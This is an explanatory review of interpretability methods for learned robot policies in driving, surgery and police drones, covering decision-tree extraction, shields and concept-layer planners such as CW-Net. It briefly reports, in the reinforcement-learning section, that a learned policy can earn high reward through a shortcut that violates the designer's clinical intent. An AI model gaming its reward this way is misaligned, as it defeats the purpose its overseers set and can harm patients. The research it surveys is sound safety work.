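# Interpretability of learned decision policies in safety-critical robots

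## What a learned robot policy is and what it means to interpret one

Robots that drive cars, cut tissue or fly to emergency calls need a rule, which roboticists call a policy, that turns sensor readings into the next movement. Engineers used to write policies by hand, and anyone who wanted to know why a machine had braked could, with patience, read the code. To produce a learned policy, a training procedure uses data to adjust the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the policy's decision rules, which are the conditions under which the robot brakes, cuts or turns. Interpretability researchers try to recover these rules, or to build policies whose rules a person can read from the start. Most of the evidence comes from transport, with less from medicine and very little from policing.

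### How training produces a policy

A policy is a function π that maps states to actions, a = π(s). For a car, the state s includes the position and speed of everything nearby, and the action a might be a steering angle and a braking force. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that a policy may also be random, giving each action a probability, and that a robot often cannot access the full state, only observations that depend on it. For example, a camera image does not show a pedestrian behind a van. In practice, π therefore often maps observations to actions.

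Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of a competent demonstrator. Each recording supplies pairs of a situation s and the demonstrator's action a, and training adjusts the network until π(s) is as close as possible to a across all the pairs. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a surgical policy this way in *SRT-H*. According to the *SRT-H* project page (2025), the training set contains about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. A known weakness of imitation is that flawless demonstrations don't show how to recover from a mistake, so the robot's first small mistake can carry it into situations the data do not cover. The team therefore deliberately put the instruments into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and included the recoveries in the training set.

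Reinforcement learning can work without a demonstrator. The robot, often a simulated one, tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher total reward. The goal is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An engineer writes the reward but not the behaviour, so a policy can earn a high reward without behaving as the engineer intended. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, describe this problem in surgery, where a policy can score well through a shortcut that violates the clinical intent.

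Companies combine the two methods. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi operator once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds those recordings, and it also trains its policy in simulation with rewards and penalties. This makes odd behaviour harder to interpret. If a pure imitator departs from human practice, it has probably failed to copy something. A policy that has also learned from its own experience may instead have found something that works better, and an observer cannot tell which from the behaviour alone.

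### How much is learned today

Engineers commonly divide a robot's software into three layers. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering angles, joint movements or rotor speeds. A learned policy can fill one of these layers or replace all three.

End-to-end learning has gone furthest in cars. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies whose networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company had worked with explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but dropped them because human values proved hard to write as code.

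Waymo's driving system still has separate modules, but they are learned. One network fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a set of objects. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. During training, error signals pass back through all three, which is why Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, as Understanding AI reports, insists that "end-to-end" describes a way of training rather than an architecture. The modules make the system somewhat easier to interpret, since an engineer can compare the list of objects with the actual street. But they also exchange learned numerical codes whose format no programmer chose, so the system as a whole is still not readable.

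The parts of Waymo's system that remain explicit are largely outside the learned core. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, though this layer also uses learned components. All of this is Waymo's own description of its product, and Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo urges on the industry also favour the company because of its head start.

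In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 surgical robots in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records up to December 2023. Forty-two of them, or 86%, move only under the surgeon's continuous control. Four can carry out preprogrammed actions for a specific task, and three can generate a plan for the individual patient. Only two had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and those features helped with registering the patient's position, steering the endoscope camera and taking measurements. Three more had machine-learning features advertised on their websites but not mentioned in their FDA summaries.

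Some surgical machines act on tissue without a hand on the controls, but this autonomy need not be learned. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) gives the examples of robots that mill bone for an implant and lasers that reshape the cornea, and calls their autonomy "programmed rather than learned". Both carry out a sequence that the surgeon has set up or approved. Interpretability research isn't needed to find out why a milling robot cut where it did, at least when it followed the plan.

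Learned surgical policies exist in the laboratory. Kim and colleagues report that, in a small test on pig organs outside the body, their policy completed the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal on all eight organs without human intervention. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies published up to March 2026. Most used simulation, and none reported a reinforcement-learning policy operating autonomously in a living person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation along regulatory lines.

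Police robots are mostly remote-controlled. The best-documented case is the drone that a department stations on a rooftop and sends to an emergency call ahead of its officers. *Drone as First Responder*, a CJTTEC technology brief for US law enforcement, describes a typical programme in which staff listen to the call and decide whether to send the drone, and a pilot flies it from a control room. Police in Miami Beach still fly most missions by hand, but are testing a feature in which an officer's body camera broadcasts its position and the drone takes off and flies there with no manual input.

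EFF, a US digital-rights group, reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 public safety agencies held the federal waivers they need to automate such flights, though not all of them had started a programme. The manufacturer Skydio reports that a single Las Vegas police pilot is now allowed to oversee up to four of its drones. EFF considers this a shift to autonomous flight based on AI. That may be right, but as with milling robots, conventional code could be enough, in this case to launch a drone on a trigger and fly it to an address. The accounts describe who launches and steers the drones, but not which parts of the flight software were trained on data. Similarly, a wheeled patrol robot needs the same software layers as a slow self-driving car, but any of those layers may or may not be learned.

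### Readable policies and explanations of unreadable ones

An interpretable policy has decision rules that a person can read and trace to the action it takes. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the policy that a separate method produces after training, and it leaves the policy itself as opaque as before. Glanois and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive quality of the model and explanation as something people do to it from outside.

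They also distinguish kinds of readability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through it by hand, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately. The type of model guarantees neither. A decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, stops being simulatable once it grows deep enough, while a neural network with only a few hidden units may be simulatable. Readability depends on the inputs as much as on the rule. "Brake if feature 212 exceeds 0.4" is a short rule, but it is useless to anyone who does not know what feature 212 stands for. Readability also depends on the reader, since the engineer who built a policy can follow things that a passenger or a legislator cannot.

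Accounts of a policy also differ in scope. A global account covers the policy's behaviour over all situations, or over a stated range of them, for example "the car slows whenever a stopped vehicle lies within 40 metres in its lane." A local account covers one action, such as why the car slowed at a particular corner on Tuesday. A crash investigator can often work with a local account, but someone who has to approve a fleet cannot, because even a thousand correct local accounts leave open what the car will do in a situation that nobody has recorded. The local account of an interpretable policy is just the part of the global rule that applied, whereas somebody has to construct both accounts for an opaque policy. A global summary constructed this way may be right in nearly all situations and still be wrong in the rare ones where people are injured.

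An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the listener and faithful if it identifies what caused the action. An explanation of any scope can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional encountered this problem when a test car kept stopping at the same spot. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* reports that there was a traffic cone on the road and the observer assumed it was the reason. After the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again.

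That rerun was a counterfactual test, in which the researchers changed one thing in the situation to see whether the action changed. It ruled out the cone, an explanation almost everyone would otherwise have accepted, but it did not show the real cause. The evidence for that came from a Concept-Wrapper Network, a layer of human-named concepts that the researchers had added to the car's planner and through which the decision must pass. Its signal for a stopped vehicle was high, although no stopped vehicle was there.

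### Errors, better strategies and what a video can show

A deviation is an action, good or bad, that differs from what demonstrators or experts would have done. An error is a deviation that serves the robot's intended purposes less well than an available alternative, or that breaks a binding constraint such as a traffic law. A novel correct strategy is a deviation that serves those purposes at least as well as expert practice, stays within the constraints, and works for reasons that hold in other situations.

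Let U(s, a) be the expected value of taking action a in situation s, measured by the robot's intended purpose. A deviation π(s) that stays within the constraints is an error if some other permitted action a′ has U(s, a′) > U(s, π(s)). Engineers already have the training reward as a formula, but it can't replace U because a policy that exploited a flaw in the reward would score highly. U has to come from outside the training process, and for most robots nobody has written it down in full.

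The condition about reasons excludes behavior that is correct only by coincidence. For example, a policy might slow beside a red shopfront because, in the training data, a concealed driveway lay just beyond it. Slowing there is sensible, but in another town the same policy will slow for red shopfronts and fail to slow for concealed driveways.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling in heavy rain along a street that looks empty, and it slows from 50 to 25 km/h where no human driver would. Nothing happens, and after a few seconds it speeds up again. A camera on the pavement records all of this.

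The car's radar may have detected a stopped vehicle further on, beyond what anyone could see. Radar works through rain, fog and dust that block a camera's view, as Waymo stresses when it argues for using several kinds of sensor. If so, slowing was better than what a human would have done, and for a reason that will also apply on other wet streets. Alternatively, the network may have represented a stopped vehicle that did not exist, as it did near the cone. In that case, the car slowed unnecessarily and risked being hit from behind. Needless braking can have worse consequences. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes inexplicably and blocks an oncoming emergency vehicle.

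The footage is identical in both cases. The cases differ in the radar record and in whatever inside the policy produced the braking, so more footage from the same camera would not help tell them apart. An engineer who has established that the car slowed for a real radar echo still has to compare slowing with driving on to show that slowing was at least as good.

Ordinary-looking behaviour is no more reliable as a guide. In another of the MIT and Motional tests, a car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver concluded that it had recognised the cyclist. According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026), the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and only emergency braking stopped the car at the last moment. A human driver would also have stopped, so an inspector who looked only into surprising actions would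 have passed the car.

Anyone who has to judge a learned policy therefore starts with its rules, either by building a policy that people can read or by examining the inside of one that they can't. With some access to the rules, they can trace a failure to its cause and then debate whether an odd action was an error or an improvement. They must then explain the answer in terms that the robot's supervisors and the people it may harm can use. The last step is deciding whether to deploy the robot, which raises the disputed question of whether the law should require readable rules at all.

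## Policies whose rules can be read directly

A readable policy is usually a decision tree. Engineers can train the tree directly, or they can train a neural network first and then copy its behaviour into a tree. Each internal node tests whether one input is above or below a threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow. For example, a node might test whether the gap to the car ahead is under 20 metres. The branches end in leaves, and each leaf holds an action. Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule, so a tree with ten leaves has ten rules.

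### Copying a network into a tree

Copying a neural network's policy into a decision tree is worthwhile because trees are hard to train by trial and error. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an older method of trial-and-error tree training on cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree scored 104 points out of 200, whereas a small neural network scored all 200. Earlier research suggests that networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better policies. If that is right, a tree can represent a good policy that trial-and-error training would never have found.

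The obvious way to copy a network is to record it at work and fit a tree to the recordings. Like other imitators, such a tree copes badly once it has made a mistake. An algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) avoids the problem by letting the copy act and looking up what the network would have done in the situations that result. However, DAgger counts every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly. It repeats four steps:

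1. Run the current policy and record the states it passes through. The network acts in the first round, and the latest tree acts in every later one.
2. Query the network for the action it would take in each recorded state, and add these pairs to a dataset that grows from round to round.
3. Give each state s the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all available actions a.
4. Draw a new sample from the dataset in proportion to the weights, and fit a fresh tree to it with a standard tree-learning algorithm.

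After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in testing. Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected if the robot takes action a in state s and the network makes every choice after that. V(s) is the expected total if the network also chooses the action in state s. If the network chooses well, w(s) is the gap in expected reward between the best and worst actions. For networks that output only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q.

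Suppose a delivery robot can keep going or brake, and the tree has room for only one test. Of the 100 states in the dataset, 60 have a clear path. The network keeps going in these, which is worth 10 points, while braking is worth 9. In another 30 the ground is rough and the network brakes, which is worth 10 points, while keeping going is worth 9. In the other 10 a pedestrian is just ahead on smooth ground, and braking is worth 8 points while keeping going is worth −42. Each pedestrian state has a weight of 50, and every other state has a weight of 1.

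If all states count equally, the best rule is "brake on rough ground", which agrees with the network in 90 of 100 states but hits a pedestrian in the other ten. "Brake for pedestrians" agrees in only 70. With VIPER's weights, the ten pedestrian states carry 500 of the 590 units of weight. The rough-ground rule's errors then total 500 units and the pedestrian rule's only 30, so VIPER selects the pedestrian rule.

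Bastani and colleagues prove that the value a copy gives up at each step, measured this way, adds up to its total shortfall in reward. They also construct a small problem in which one policy agrees with the original in every state but one and earns no reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. The percentage of matching actions, the natural figure to quote for a copy, can therefore be badly misleading.

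On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that achieved the maximum score, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. Cart-pole needed only three nodes, one for a test and two for actions. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189). The algorithm may be responsible for some of this size, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

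Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly for verification, which means proving mathematically that a policy has some property across a range of states. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in testing. But an automated solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers examined the case by hand, found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and added a node at the top to override it. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses.

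That proof relies on an exact model of how the ball and paddle move. The researchers had no such model for the real game, so for that game they could only measure how far the inputs can shift before the tree's action changes. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A leading tool for neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

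### Training the readable form directly

Reinforcement learning usually trains a neural network with gradients, which measure how the reward would change if each number in the network changed slightly. The training procedure adjusts the numbers accordingly. This does not work on an ordinary decision tree, because a slight shift in a threshold usually changes no decision and occasionally reverses one.

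Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, solve this with what they call Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, or ICCTs. They start from a soft split, which replaces the yes-or-no test at a node with a probability:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w holds a weight for each input, b is the threshold, and α sets how sharply the probability y changes near the threshold. The function is smooth, so gradients exist. But a soft tree is not readable, because every node mixes all the inputs and every leaf contributes a little to every action.

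Earlier researchers trained a soft tree, then hardened it by keeping only the input with the largest weight at each node and turning the node's probability into a yes-or-no decision. The hardened tree is a different policy and may perform much worse. In a simulated lane-keeping task, soft trees scored about 465 on average, and their hardened versions about −43,500.

An ICCT avoids this mismatch by hardening its splits throughout training, so it always acts on the hard splits. The training procedure computes gradients from the soft ones. In the researchers' example, a node has inputs (2, 3), weights (2, 1), a threshold b of 1 and a steepness α of 1. Hardening drops the second input, which has the smaller weight, and leaves 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. This gives a soft probability of about 0.95, which hardening turns into a yes. A reader sees only the test "is the first input greater than 0.5?", which is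 also the test the policy used in training.

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so a tree with one fixed action per leaf can adjust them only in steps. An ICCT can have a linear formula at each leaf, and the designer limits how many inputs each formula may use. One rule from a tree that lands a simulated spacecraft applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. It sets the main engine to 2.1 times the tilt angle plus 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 times the tilt angle minus 0.5, so an engineer can check both settings with a calculator.

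The table gives average scores on four simulated driving tasks, with the number of parameters in brackets. In the last three tasks, the policy controls one car and has to keep the surrounding traffic flowing.

| Task | ICCT, two inputs per leaf formula | Largest neural network | Tree copied from that network with DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 458.5 (125) | 478.2 (69,377) | 395.2 (46) |
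| Single-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 121.7 (77,569) | 121.5 (46) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,011.9 (83,458) | 1,249.4 (122) |
| Figure-of-eight | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,104.3 (73,473) | 1,113.8 (46) |

Paleja and colleagues claim that their trees outperform neural networks by up to 33%. That figure comes from the multi-lane ring and uses the average of three networks, including one about as small as the tree. The best of the three networks scored 1,239.5, only about 3% below the best tree. Small trees do match large networks on these tasks with several hundred times fewer parameters. The case for training trees directly is weaker, since a copied tree got the highest score on the figure-of-eight.

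The researchers also simulated a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, where the car joins from one ramp and leaves by a later one. The policy receives 19 numbers about the car and its nearest neighbours. A tree with four leaves and 49 parameters earned the highest return and made no unsafe lane changes in ten test runs. A mid-sized network also made none, but the largest network made three and once braked so hard that the researchers counted it as a collision. Another four-leaf tree, whose leaf formulas used one input instead of two, made 30 unsafe lane changes, more than any other policy. This tree is as readable as the first, so somebody still has to inspect it.

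Programmatic policies are another readable form besides trees. Each is a short program in a restricted language, and it can combine inputs in ways that a series of threshold tests cannot. These programs are hard to find. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), methods that don't copy a neural network need either carefully designed building blocks or a large language model to explain the result. Bastani and colleagues note that an early programmatic method did worse than neural networks even on the simple cart-pole task.

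### Shields with readable rules

Engineers can also let an opaque network control the robot and restrict its actions with readable rules. A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, leaving the policy to choose among the rest. To compute a shield, engineers need a formal statement of what must not happen and a model of the world that lists a finite number of states and gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

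Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state as the probability of a safety violation within h steps even if the robot acts as safely as it can. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states that may follow it, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′

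The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the user. A state is "safe" if every action passes and "critical" if only some do. It is "dangerous" if no action passes but no violation has happened yet, in which case the shield permits only the least risky action. It is "unsafe" if a violation has already happened.

The resulting shield is a lookup table that may have hundreds of thousands of entries, so it is hardly more readable than a neural network. Rieder and colleagues therefore convert it into a hierarchy of trees. The top tree sorts states into the four categories. Below it, a separate tree for each critical or dangerous leaf shows which actions the shield allows there. At the bottom, a tree of possible futures shows what could follow from a blocked action.

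In one example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle and an operator wants to know why it is not allowed to hold its speed. The top tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The next tree shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. The last tree shows that holding the current speed would leave the vehicle 2 metres from the obstacle after one step, and that even braking from there would end in a collision within two more steps.

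The researchers tested the method on highway driving, with a required gap of 20 metres, and on an aircraft that must stay close to the centre line while taxiing. The sizes below are in table entries for the shield and nodes for the trees.

| Test | Shield | One tree for the whole shield | Top tree | Second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
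| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The hierarchy helps most on the largest problem, where an operator would read about a hundred nodes instead of 555. On the small problems, a single tree was already short. In a further test on randomly generated grids of slippery ice with holes, from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 squares, the trees were again orders of magnitude smaller than the shields.

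The top tree reproduces the classification exactly, because the model has a finite number of states and the learning algorithm can keep splitting until it classifies every state correctly. The shield's guarantees, however, hold only for the model. If the model is wrong about how quickly other cars brake, the tree will accurately reproduce a mistaken rule. The short trees also depend on inputs defined by hand, such as the distance to the nearest hole. The researchers have not yet tested the explanations on users.

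A shield's explanation covers only what the robot may not do. It would do little to explain why a car slows to 25 km/h on an apparently empty street in the rain, because slowing down would normally be permitted and the reason for choosing it would still be inside the network.

### Where readability runs out

The original network did not make the mistake that the solver found in the tree for simplified Pong, although Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot rule out other mistakes in the network. This difference matters if the network controls the robot, because the tree is then only a post-hoc explanation. If the tree is in control, its rules are the actual rules, wherever they came from. Paleja and colleagues criticise copied trees as mere approximations, in line with Cynthia Rudin's argument for using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. This criticism applies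 much less to trees that replace a network than to trees that explain one.

A tree can be too large to read even when it is the policy itself. A binary tree of 769 nodes has 385 leaves, and therefore 385 rules. The half-cheetah tree has nearly 4,900. Nobody could work through trees of this size by hand, but a crash investigator can still use them to explain a single action correctly, and a solver can check whether they satisfy a stated property.

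Even small trees can contain unnecessary tests. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows a learned cart-pole tree with two tests that make no difference, because both outcomes lead to the same action. The paper also presents a neural network for cart-pole as a worksheet for people to follow. The worksheet was "exceptionally complicated", even though the network had no hidden layer.

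A harder limit is that a tree is readable only if its inputs mean something to a person. All the trees described so far use such inputs, including speeds, distances and angles. The Pong network worked from images, but the tree copied from it received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. A tree that tested single pixels would have explicit rules but still be unreadable. Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most verification needs a model in those terms anyway. On a real car, however, a learned perception system has to supply the numbers. If it detects a stopped vehicle that does not exist, as happened in the MIT and Motional tests, a readable tree will apply a sensible rule and brake unnecessarily.

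### Measuring readability

The most direct way to measure a policy's readability is to have people work out its outputs by hand. Paleja and colleagues had 34 participants do this for an ICCT and a neural network. Participants were faster and more accurate with the tree, and rated it as more interpretable. Writing the tree out as paragraphs made no significant difference. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic situation improved the results. The study shows that people can follow a tree's rules, but it did not test whether they can spot a dangerous rule, which an inspector has to do.

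Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, measured how readable compact neural policies are. These policies have few enough neurons for a person to examine one by one. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from the robot's state. Each path through the tree gives the conditions under which the neuron responds in a certain way. In a half-cheetah policy, one neuron's activity followed the phases of the stride, and another's peaked when the robot was about to trip or flip over.

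A network is easiest to understand this way if each neuron corresponds to one recognisable situation, a property that researchers call disentanglement. Wang and colleagues tried three measures of it. One is how little a neuron's activity varies along a single path, and another is whether each neuron is tied to only one path. The third, the mutual information gap, worked best. For a path P, it is

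(I(z₁; P) − I(z₂; P)) / H(P)

where H(P) is the initial uncertainty about whether the robot is in the situation that P describes, and I(z; P) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the activity z of a neuron is known. The neurons z₁ and z₂ are the most and second most informative about P. The final score averages the gap over all paths, with a correction for paths that overlap. A high score means that single neurons reliably signal single situations.

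The researchers tested the measures by comparing them with the number and length of the extracted rules and the number of new terms in them. Earlier experiments had linked these quantities to how quickly people can use an explanation and how satisfied they are with it. The rank correlations for the mutual information gap were between 0.42 and 0.51 for a pendulum and half-cheetah, and between 0.66 and 0.77 for a policy that drives from camera images. These results are encouraging but not strong evidence, because the driving result ranks only six networks, the measures and the rule statistics come from the same extracted trees, and no people took part.

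Neural circuit policies, a compact type of network derived from worm-inspired designs, scored best. Their gap in the driving task was 0.39, against 0.20 for the runner-up, although another network had slightly fewer and shorter rules. The driving test also shows a way around the pixel problem, because the trees describe each neuron in terms of the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre, even though the network sees only images. But people chose those two quantities in advance, and the network may rely on something else. The trees are also post-hoc explanations of neurons, with the same risk of error as any other copy.

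### Choosing a form

If a perception system already gives the policy a few dozen meaningful numbers, a tree is worth trying before anything larger, since trees with four to sixteen leaves were enough for the simulated driving tasks. If the policy works directly from images, none of the tree methods will produce readable rules without an intermediate description of the scene. A compact network with a tree for each neuron is then a partial substitute, useful for forming hypotheses about what the network does but not for proving anything.

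For a task with a short list of possible actions and a network that already performs well, VIPER is the simplest choice. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several robots that act together. An ICCT suits smooth steering or acceleration and can be trained without a network to copy. With either method, it makes sense to train trees of several sizes and keep the smallest one that passes the safety tests, because the Interstate 94 results show that similar trees can behave very differently. If only a tree with hundreds of leaves performs well enough, software can still check it, but engineers should not present it to a regulator as a policy that people can read.

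The choice also depends on what must be proved. Some requirements concern only the policy's output, such as that a car never accelerates beyond a set limit when a person is within five metres. Paleja and colleagues show that the time needed to check such a requirement on an ICCT grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. A proof that the car never hits anyone also requires a model of how the car and the people around it move. If such a model exists and has a manageable number of states, a shield can enforce the requirement on a network that is too complex to copy.

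These recommendations rest on tests in games and with simulated vehicles and bodies, and on one demonstration in which an ICCT controlled one of 14 small robot cars on a figure-of-eight track. None of the tests involved a surgical or police robot. Surgery looks especially difficult for these methods because soft tissue seen through an endoscope is hard to describe with a few dozen numbers and even harder to model exactly.

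## Neural policies that pass through named concepts or stated reasons

A network that drives through a crowded street may be too complicated to replace with a readable decision tree, but one of its stages can still be readable. Engineers insert a narrow layer near the end of the network and train each unit in it to represent a named concept, such as "close to cyclist". The final decision stage receives only the outputs of these units. Everything before this concept layer remains opaque. Other designs put ordinary sentences near the end instead, such as an instruction for a surgical robot's next movement or a written reason for a driving manoeuvre.

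The stopped-vehicle signal in the MIT and Motional tests came from such a layer, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026. They present their work as the first real-world demonstration of a self-driving car that gives causally faithful explanations without driving worse.

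### How CW-Net chooses a path

The team started from an existing planner, a neural network that never sees a camera image. It receives a symbolic description of the scene, s, from the perception module, covering the car, other road users, the map and the route. It then works in four steps:

1. A scene encoder H turns the description into a list of numbers, h = H(s).
2. A generator G proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
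3. A second encoder E combines the scene with each candidate into another list of numbers, zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
4. A reward layer R gives each candidate a score, and the car follows the candidate with the highest one.

The planner's choice is therefore

chosen trajectory = the τᵢ with the largest R(E(h, τᵢ))

The score estimates how closely a candidate resembles what a human driver would do in that scene. The planner learned it from 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of having an engineer write one.

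None of the numbers in zᵢ has a name. CW-Net removes R and puts two new layers in its place. A concept classifier C turns zᵢ into one value for each named concept, and a new reward layer R′ computes the score from those values alone:

chosen trajectory = the τᵢ with the largest R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The researchers train the two layers together. The classifier learns to match labels for the type of scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the reward layer learns to pick the trajectory that the original planner would have picked. H, G and E stay frozen, so a company can add the concept layer to its existing planner. However, the classifier can only use information that the frozen encoders pass on.

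Suppose the car can carry on or brake, and R′ doubles the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" and subtracts the value for "close to another vehicle". With invented values, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3 |

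The car brakes. If the stopped-vehicle value had been 0.3 for both candidates, braking would have scored 0.3 and the car would have carried on, so the concept caused the braking. But the car would also have carried on if the value had been 0.8 for both, by 1.4 to 1.3. The choice depends on how the candidates differ, but the test car's dashboard showed concept percentages only for the chosen trajectory. A driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle: 80%" therefore doesn't see the value for carrying on.

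CW-Net grew out of an earlier design, the prototype-wrapper network, which compares the current situation with particular examples from training. An engineer can put the old scene beside the new one and see what they share. CW-Net instead uses concepts, each of which covers a whole class of scenes. Kenny and colleagues find concepts more robust, and a concept shows which part of the training data is influencing the car at a given moment. However, it doesn't explain why the concept became active. They suggest that a future planner could use both prototypes and concepts.

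### Driving scores and concept accuracy

The researchers tested driving on nuPlan, a large public benchmark, in closed-loop simulation, where the car's own actions determine what happens next. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. In the preprint, adding CW-Net's concept layer to this planner changed no driving metric by more than 1%. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) instead describes the 1% figure as a comparison with top driving algorithms.

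The two planners can make different choices in individual scenes even though their averages are within 1% of each other. As with a tree copied from a network, the explanations describe the new policy, so they explain the car's behaviour only while that policy is driving.

Concept detection was much less accurate than the driving. On data held back from training, the preprint gives a mean accuracy of 54%, a recall of 77% and a precision of 23%. Recall is the share of scenes labeled with a concept in which the classifier detects it, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. If the classifier had these average figures for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 100 test scenes carried that label, it would detect the concept correctly in 77 of them and wrongly in about 258 others.

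Some of these false alarms may come from how the scenes were labelled. If each scene has only one label, a classifier that correctly detects a stopped car in a scene labelled "close to cyclist" will be marked wrong. The final version may have reduced this problem, since Zewe reports a training set of 130 million examples with several labelled concepts in each scene. The supplementary results of the *Nature* paper still show errors in concept classification, according to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

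### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues then installed CW-Net in a real car and drove it on a closed course and a private lot. A safety driver sat at the wheel, a support engineer set the destinations and a researcher directed the tests. In three situations, the concepts on the display did not match what the driver believed.

In one case, the car kept stopping just short of a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took over and moved the car further from them. The value fell and the car set off again. The researchers also fitted a relationship between the concept and the car's speed across all their tests, and it correctly predicted the stop and the restart.

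This is decent evidence against the driver's theory, though moving a car changes more than its distance from parked vehicles. The test also used a variant of the CW-Net architecture, so the result may not apply to the standard design.

The traffic cone is a cleaner test because the researchers could remove it and leave everything else in place. "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped. To compare the runs with and without the cone, the researchers aligned the recordings in time and computed the distance between them. The distance was 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for the speed, while randomly chosen events were more than 200 apart on average. Across the tests, the car tended to slow when this concept rose above 0.5.

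Removing the cone could not show that the concept was responsible. An engineer could test this more directly by holding the stopped-vehicle value down for every candidate trajectory and checking whether the planner drives on, as in the invented example above. Since R′ has no other input, the engineer could run this test on a recording, without a car. To find out what in the scene had activated the concept, the engineer would need further reruns, removing other objects or parts of the map one at a time.

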